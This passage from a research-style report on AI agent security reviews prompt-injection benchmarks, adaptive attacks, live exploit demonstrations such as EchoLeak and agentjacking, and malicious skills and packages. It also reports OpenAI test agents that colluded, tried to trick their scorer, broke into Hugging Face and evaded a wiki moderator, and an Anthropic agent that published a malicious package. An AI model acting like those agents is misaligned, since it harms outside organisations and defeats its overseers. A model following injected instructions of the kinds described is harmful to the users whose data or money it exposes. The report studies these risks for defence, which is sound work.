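Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, also held the model fixed, but they changed the whole harness. They asked coding agents to set up software projects whose documentation led to a package that had a misleading name, came from an untrusted source, or had a known security flaw. They used twelve scenarios and nine combinations of harness and model, with 10 or 30 runs for each. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported the package before installing it, because installation alone can run an attacker's code.

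Claude Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted source in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI with identical project files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI, where it caught a different untrusted source in all 10 runs, compared with none of 10 in Claude Code.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause for approval before a command runs, and the second to security instructions that Copilot CLI gives the model. Both explanations are plausible. The experiment shows that the choice of harness can decide the outcome, but because the harnesses differ in several ways, it does not show which feature is responsible.

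The type of attack mattered at least as much. In one scenario, the project's list of packages contained slightly misspelled names, and the agents caught these in all 270 runs. In another, the list specified versions with published security flaws, and the agents installed them in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the flaw in 28 of its 30 runs, but only after installing the package.

Lack of knowledge about the flaws doesn't fully explain the models' behavior. On one such package, an instruction to check versions against known vulnerabilities raised Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10. In tests on three OpenAI models, general warnings about names and sources had no effect on this type of attack. A firm's security prompt may therefore protect only against the dangers it mentions.

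### Contests and system cards

Most comparisons of leading models come from public contests, specialist testing firms and system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model. Gray Swan, a testing company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker in December 2026. Within 15 attacks per scenario, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, had a rate of 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

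Gray Swan (2026) pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes, but it also runs private evaluations for AI developers. Nvidia was its partner on 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, and Nvidia's model had the worst injection score, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The results don't show that publishing weights makes a model easier to hijack, because the models also differ in their training.

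Developers report the figures in system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded against the model in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives corresponding rates of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the smaller versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic benefits from a comparison that its own model wins, but the later tracker also placed Anthropic's models close behind Google's.

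These results depend heavily on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol might seem nearly as robust as Opus 5 if judged only by single attacks, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. The next table compares several published rates with those predicted by the earlier formula, which assumes that every attempt has an equal, independent chance of success.

| Model and test | One attempt | After more attempts | Predicted by the formula |
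|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from the news site VentureBeat. In every case the risk rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, an average success rate of 3.1% per attempt could arise if each attempt had a 15.5% chance of working in a fifth of scenarios and no chance in the rest. At least one of fifteen attempts would then succeed in about 18% of scenarios,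 close to the observed rate. For a firm whose agent is in the vulnerable fifth, the chance of at least one success would be 92%.

Attack success also depends on the agent's working environment. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

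Safeguards later worked much better in a web browser. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 model, they cut the attacks' success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Opus 5 then had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents meet, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

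Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports tests run without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. But it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists injection can still be vulnerable to misuse.

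OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with these. In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on one type of connection to outside software, using attacks it already knew, and reported the share that failed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness of 99.99% when the attacker writes to the model directly and 97.13% when the instructions arrive in outside content, so attacks succeeded 0.01% and 2.87% of the time. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads other people's documents. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6.

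In a large public contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3% of the total. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Opus 4.5 is about a tenth of its single-attempt rate in the table above. The contest counted every attempt, including weak ones, while the Gray Swan test used attacks that were already very strong.

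Large numbers of failed attempts also don't prove that a system is secure. Willison (2026), discussing a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed, accepts that training has made injection much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

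Many tests use a fixed set of attacks, which makes them easy to run and repeat. But a developer can train a model to resist those attacks without making it much safer against new ones. OpenAI's latest models do so well on common robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). The company has trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that the standard tests miss.

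An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. He and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "adaptive". The attacker may know which defence is in place and design an attack around it, or may try an attack, observe what the agent does, and revise the attack, like the supplier who rewords a rejected invoice.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how revising attacks affected their success rate on 1,024 web tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Attackers who could revise their attacks over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

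| Model | Original attack | Up to 64 attempts with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

A buyer who relied on the first column would choose GPT-5.5, even though Sonnet 5 does far better in the second. The adaptive attackers had two advantages that real attackers often have, more attempts and the chance to learn from them, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

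Success rates also depended on the attacker's goal. Adaptive attacks against Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the goal was to influence the agent's answer, but 7.90% when it was to change something in the application. The second kind is more dangerous for an agent that can make payments, so the overall rate may overstate the risk of a wrong payment and understate the risk of a misleading report to the clerk.

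*Conartist* (2026) found a similar gap for an agent that uses the model Qwen3.5-Plus to operate a computer through its screen. Attacks that tried to do everything in one step never succeeded, and handwritten attacks with several steps succeeded 2.95% of the time. An automated attacker that adapted to the agent succeeded 32.12% of the time.

Defences that looked strong in their original tests have often proved weak against attackers who adapt to them. *AutoPI* (2026) summarises an earlier study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. In another study, attackers with full knowledge of the system succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of eight agent defences.

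Tests with an adaptive attacker can still make a system look safer than it is if the attacker is weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes automated attackers that learn by trial and error, with a reward for each success. Two earlier versions never succeeded against the leading models, so they received no rewards to learn from. Their failure was therefore evidence about the attackers' training as well as the models' strength.

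### Why more training attacks can produce a weaker defence

Developers retrain their agents on the attacks they discover. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a stronger agent. They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

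The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each set and tested both on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attack methods not used in either copy's training. They recorded the success rate of whichever method worked best. Attacks hijacked the copy trained on 7,132 attacks in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%) and the copy trained on 4,282 in 11 (27.5%).

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with another form of retraining, in which the model imitates recorded examples of good behaviour instead of learning from rewards. They also built an attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which found more attacks on both models than either of the other tools.

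| Model and form of retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

PISmith's larger set produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three gaps were only one or two tasks out of 40. PIPETTE-Red's set was the largest and produced the strongest defence every time. The study gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always help, but only weak evidence that a larger set does harm.

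He and colleagues think the variety of attacks explains much of the difference. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety but measure it by wording, which a tool can change while keeping the same trick. An agent retrained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick and little else.

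PIPETTE-Red measures variety differently, by comparing the strategies behind attacks. A language model describes how each successful attack misleads the agent, and the system reduces these descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. It then scores each new attack from 0 to 1 according to how fully the known strategies explain it. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 minus this score, so it can gain nearly a full point if its strategy is new but almost nothing if it only rewords an old attack. Failed attacks earn no extra reward.

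To check their explanation, the researchers used the same score to measure how well each tool's collection covered a separate group of attacks as the collection grew. RL-Hammer's coverage soon levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first stages. PIPETTE-Red's rose to about 0.60. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the tools also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the researchers also didn't compare the language model's scores with human judgements.

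Retraining can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Training Qwen3-4B by imitation protected it better than training it with rewards, but imitation training on PISmith's attacks lowered its success on ordinary tasks from 61.86% to 53.61%. The complete PIPETTE system adds a retraining method meant to avoid this. It trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and gives feedback on individual words of the agent's output as well as on the final result. With this method, the model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before retraining.

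The retrained agents also resisted attackers fairly well when the attackers could revise their attacks about 250 times. On GPT-OSS-20B, the most vulnerable of the three models in this test, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 92.5% to 10%. On Qwen3.6-27B it fell from 70% to 5%, though the share of the user's tasks that the agent finished under attack fell from 97.5% to 90%.

These percentages don't measure everyday risk. According to Help Net Security, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, which would tend to make the rates higher than on ordinary tasks. But the attacker was a small model with four billion parameters, and a stronger one with more attempts might succeed more often.

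### Vehicles and robots

All of these experiments used software agents, so their success rates can't be applied directly to physical machines. An altered road sign has to mislead a car at changing distances and angles and in different light, while the car's camera captures it many times. An attack that works on one photograph in a laboratory may therefore fail on the road. False sensor signals may also fail, because a vehicle may check its camera against radar or a stored map, and an attacker would then have to mislead more than one source.

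The software results are more relevant to a robot that takes instructions through a language model. A written notice or spoken command could reach the model much as a sentence planted in an invoice reaches the invoice agent. Fixed limits on the robot's speed, force or movement could restrict the harm, as a payment limit does for the invoice agent.

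## What has happened to autonomous systems in use?

Tests measure how often an attack works when somebody tries it. They can't show how often anybody tries, or what a successful attack costs its victim. Evidence about that has to come from systems in use. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on live products, criminals have attacked real users, and some agents have exceeded their authority with no outside attacker at all. (The leak of Claude Code's source code was none of these, since it exposed a design without hijacking an agent.)

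### Demonstrations on live products

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions that read like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email along with internal documents, Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

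Copilot had little autonomy and couldn't send email by itself, but it still had all three parts of Willison's trifecta, because loading an image could send data out. The researchers found a gap in each of Microsoft's three safeguards: a classifier for injected text, a filter on links, and a list of approved sites.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, and the flaw was in a real product, but there is no sign that anyone used it against customers. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The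 stolen data left from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025, and the demonstration is not evidence that criminals used it.

In June 2026, the firm Tenet Security reported an attack on coding agents that it called "agentjacking". The attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with a project's public key, which websites publish so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Tenet submitted fake reports containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent read the advice and ran the command in it with the developer's full permissions. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents did this even when told to ignore untrusted data.

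The agents read Sentry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes MCP as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A program that offers a tool through MCP is called an MCP server, or tool server. Here the tool server worked as intended, and the attack was in the data it passed to the agents.

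Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test code. Only this last number shows the attack working inside real companies. Dividing 100 by 2,388 wouldn't give a success rate, because an organisation can have an exposed key without having an agent that reads Sentry.

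Sentry blocked the text that Tenet had used but declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry has a point, because an error report has to contain text from outside, just as an invoice does. The same attack could arrive in a support ticket, so a fix at Sentry alone would leave agents exposed elsewhere.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes another demonstration, involving a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could fake a user's click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high by default, but critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", a mode in which the assistant would read everything silently. The ratings are Manifold's opinion, but both are for the same flaw and differ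 only because of whether the assistant needed the user's approval to act.

Requiring approval before an agent acts is more useful than a warning that comes too late. The firm Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to Manus, an agent connected to Gmail. Manus recognised a plain version and alerted its owner, but it ran the code in a disguised version before alerting them, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

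Even one demonstration of this kind proves that an attack got past the safeguards in a product people were using, which a benchmark can't prove. It doesn't prove that criminals have found the same flaw. Published demonstrations also can't be used to estimate a typical success rate, because researchers seldom report on products they failed to break.

### Attacks on real users

In October 2026, the firm Forever Security reported malware written for AI agents on a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company found a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for files with this name, which normally hold a project's standing instructions. This one looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which let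 whoever holds them use an account without logging in. The delivery method was new, but the package was about two years old.

Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and reproduced it on both Codex and Claude Code. Its researchers couldn't establish how the file had arrived, and only assume that a compromised website placed it there through the browser. The case is good evidence that somebody built an attack that relies on agents following instructions and got it onto a real machine. But it rests on one vendor's account and doesn't show how many other machines held the same file. The agents' developers also have no bug to patch, because agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md.

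Some attackers have made money using malicious skills. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes skills as folders of instructions, sometimes including code, that teach an agent a task. On 1 February 2026, a researcher found nine malicious skills from one attacker on ClawHub, a marketplace for skills. Levi's *ClawHub supply chain attack* reports that users had downloaded them about 6,880 times. The security vendor Straiker reports that malicious ClawHub skills emptied users' cryptocurrency wallets. This is stronger evidence of harm than the download count, because a download may not lead to a loss.

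Attackers have also tried to get payments without persuading anyone to install anything. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such a page proves an attempt, but proving that it succeeded would take a record of an agent that visited the page and paid.

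Many other confirmed attacks went after the software around agents, not the model's tendency to follow instructions:

- The publisher of a tool server called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions and then added a line of code that stole data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).
- In March 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models, was available for three hours. Nearly 47,000 downloads took place in that time.
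- In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware infected software packages and used the configuration files of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. OpenAI confirmed that the first wave had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited number of credentials, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.
- Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file, in a folder for the AI code editor Cursor, that led to the download of an attacker's code. An analyst confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a hacking group it tracks.

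Attackers could have used most of these methods against software without AI. Corrupting a popular package, for example, is an old technique. But agents make it more rewarding, because a compromised agent may already have passwords and permission to run commands. Agents may also install packages without anyone watching.

To judge the danger of autonomy, it helps to ask whether an attack would have worked without an agent. The AGENTS.md file and the payment websites would have done nothing unless a person read the text and obeyed it. The LiteLLM attack could have reached any program that installed the package, whether or not it used an agent. A single count of "attacks on AI agents" would combine both kinds.

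### Ox Security's study of tools and skills

Ox Security, a software security vendor, looked for attacks in 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components were MCP servers, agent skills, and packages from the general JavaScript and Python collections, npm and PyPI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious used prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or output. Another 16% figure covers flagged servers with code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% had instructions telling agents to send data out.

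The 22% is a share of flagged servers, not of all servers. If a hypothetical marketplace had 10,000 servers and Ox flagged 100, instruction-based attacks would appear in 22 of them, or 0.22% of all servers. The percentage also depends on how Ox flags servers, because a scanner that checks more thoroughly for suspicious instructions will find more of them. The study is therefore better evidence of which methods attackers use than of how likely a given tool is to be dangerous.

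The results suggest that scanning only for malicious code would miss a lot. A skill can consist entirely of ordinary sentences, and an Ox researcher points out that the agent reading them already has the permissions the attacker needs.

According to the magazine, 67% of servers ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled, so outsiders couldn't verify the code. The magazine doesn't make clear whether this is 67% of all the servers or only of the flagged ones. Publishing the source code wouldn't be enough to reassure customers of these servers, because they couldn't check that it was the code actually running, and the publisher could change the running code at any time. Ox found an identifiable source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

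Comparing a new version with an old one might have exposed postmark-mcp, whose early versions were clean. But 82% of the malicious components were malicious in the first version Ox saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with. Checks before publication would help more in these cases, but marketplaces may not be making them. OX Security claims on its website that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review. The company sells a remedy for this problem, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

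### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on these models reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No person had directed them to do any of this, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

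Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject them. OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

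Some agents also took goals from other agents. One agent paused after recognising that it shouldn't attack Hugging Face, but another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The message resembled prompt injection, though no outside attacker wrote it. The incident also supports Zhang and colleagues' worry about networks of agents.

The incident complicates the earlier argument that an agent's permissions largely determine how much damage it can do. OpenAI hadn't given these agents permission to use Hugging Face's systems, but they reached the company's servers anyway. An agent that is good at finding flaws and leaked passwords can reach more systems than it has permission to use. Anyone who hijacked such an agent might gain the same access, although the incident didn't test that.

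An ordinary invoice agent is much less likely to behave like this. OpenAI had given these agents a hacking test, with reduced safeguards and some tasks that may have had no solution. Almost all the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198 out of 898 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

The outside investigation was also narrow. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports this limit. The investigators did not examine how far the compromise went or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the account of the damage comes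 mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood took no payment for the work.

This was one of several such incidents. Townsend's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded its moderator's attempts to remove them. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

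In one of Anthropic's cases, a test agent published a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software. SC Media reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials exposed there to enter a security vendor's infrastructure.

These incidents show that an agent can harm outsiders even when nobody has attacked it, so a firm that defended its agent only against injected text would still be exposed. But the incidents happened during developers' training and tests, not in customers' everyday work, so they can't show how often a released product would cause such harm.

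### What incident counts cannot show

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the main risks of applications built on language models. Its 2026 list was the first to use recorded incidents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' votes counted for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

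OWASP says few successful injections reach a public database because teams work so hard to stop them. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely tried, or if victims didn't recognise what had happened. A firm whose invoice agent pays a fraudster, for example, may record the loss as ordinary fraud.

"Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a system too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, rose to third place, a ranking supported by both the votes and the incidents. This is consistent with the view that autonomy adds risk, though the category also covers functions and permissions.

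Incident counts also don't give a rate comparable with the 1% in the earlier formula, because nobody has a reliable total of agents in use, let alone of the untrusted items they read. Ten hijacked invoice agents a year would be much more alarming if firms ran a hundred of them than if they ran a million.

The same problem affects comparisons between products. The workflow tool n8n has 57 published security advisories, Claude Code has 22 and the coding agent Roo-Code has 11. A product can have many advisories because it is badly made, because it has many users and researchers examine it closely, or because its developer is unusually willing to publish flaws. A buyer who chose the product with the fewest advisories could get one that nobody had checked.

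Reporting is uneven as well. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents and five days before OpenAI said so publicly. A victim can therefore report an attack without knowing that an AI agent carried it out. Many of the organisations that OpenAI later notified may never have found out on their own, and a developer that doesn't search its logs will have fewer incidents to report. Legal reporting duties could reduce this gap, but only for incidents that developers notice. METR wants independent investigators to have much more access, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

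Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that sell protection, and their counts of malicious skills differ widely. *The New Supply Chain Frontier*, a blog post by the vendor Obot, reports that Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among the 3,984 it scanned, or 1.9%, while Antiy counted 1,184 in a single campaign on ClawHub. Straiker puts the share on ClawHub at about 5%, but its figure includes doubtful skills as well as plainly malicious ones. Different samples and definitions, rather than dishonesty, could account for much of this variation.

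A vendor's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt its incident totals than its account of a particular case. Forever Security gains from making agent malware sound common, but it also had access to a customer's machine, which an academic researcher probably would not have had. Victims and AI developers often have an incentive to say little, and there is no reason to expect their underreporting to cancel out vendors' exaggeration.

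## When is algorithmic bias a security weakness?

Most of the attacks described so far work by getting false instructions or malicious code into an agent. An attacker needs neither if the agent already makes mistakes in a predictable direction. For example, the invoice agent is lenient towards one accounting program's layout, so a fraudster can use that layout to send an ordinary-looking bill with no hidden text for a filter to find.

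Algorithmic bias can bear on security in four ways:

- An attacker exploits a bias the system already has.
- An attacker creates a bias or makes one worse.
- The system resists attack less well for some groups, or some kinds of input, than for others.
- An autonomous system's own decisions become its later data, so a bias renews itself.

### Exploiting an existing bias

Shopping agents provide some of the clearest evidence, because sellers profit directly from a skewed choice and researchers can change one detail at a time. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked three models to buy one of eight products, shown in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random, so differences in quality couldn't explain an effect of position. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet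 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

The researchers estimated these effects with a conditional logit model. It gives each product a score *U*, which adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews. The chance of choosing product *j* is then

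exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum covers all eight products. Adding *β* to a product's score multiplies the odds of choosing it by exp(*β*). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. The same label raised it to 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list instead of a web page. Sellers could also gain by rewriting their product descriptions. When a second model rewrote one product's description without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the most effective one raised market share by 23.6 points.

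The speed of an offer can matter as much as its position. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third, so a business could gain more from answering quickly than from offering a better price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every false credential, scare story and injected instruction in the same market, yet in some conditions it took the first offer every time. A firm that tested its agent only for prompt injection would miss this weakness.

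In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such a bias in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to the description of one. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The increase at that point is the sentence's "price-equivalent". They varied which product came first and which carried the sentence, to cancel out any preference for one position or product.

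| Sentence added to a pair of headphones | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

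For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 product. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product at least 95% of the time with each of six additions, although their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Counting only those choices would have hidden the differences between the additions. The table doesn't rank the models by how easily such claims sway them, because a low figure can also mean that a model is highly sensitive to price.

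Not every row shows a bias, either. Ten thousand customers are some evidence that a product is good, and a sensible shopper might pay a little more for it. But the "keep it" and "returns it" sentences state the same fact, so wording alone explains GPT-4o's 22.3%.

Shopping seldom has one right answer, so it is hard to say when an agent has erred. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on choices with a known best option. In its hiring test, the best candidate meets three criteria and each of the others meets exactly two. The researchers then add a flattering detail, such as a chief executive's recommendation, to one of the weaker candidates. Across hiring, shopping and the review of academic papers, the agents often fell for such details even though they could identify the best option. The researchers deliberately kept the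 gap in quality small, so the result doesn't show that flattery would get a plainly bad candidate chosen. Some of the details, such as an invented MIT degree, are also lies that could mislead a careful person.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different biases. Even where a bias persists, exploiting it isn't always an attack. A truthful description written to appeal to GPT-4.1 is close to ordinary marketing, while a false best-seller claim is deception. A supplier who uses a trusted layout to get a false bill paid is more clearly carrying out an attack, even though anyone may use the layout.

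### Errors that many systems share

A bias is more useful to an attacker if many systems share it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that AI agents show their biases uniformly and consistently. A platform that adjusts its rankings for profit and sellers who adjust their listings can then each learn, by trial and error, to exploit the same bias. This can happen without any agreement between them, and even if the platform doesn't understand why its new ranking earns more.

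The experiments support this argument better for copies of one model than for different models. All three of Allouah's models favored the top row, but a seller who paid for the first column would have gained only with GPT-4.1. Buecheler and colleagues warn against assuming that an audit of one model applies to another. Even an update can reverse a bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release. An attacker who has tuned his invoices to one version may therefore have to retune them for the next.

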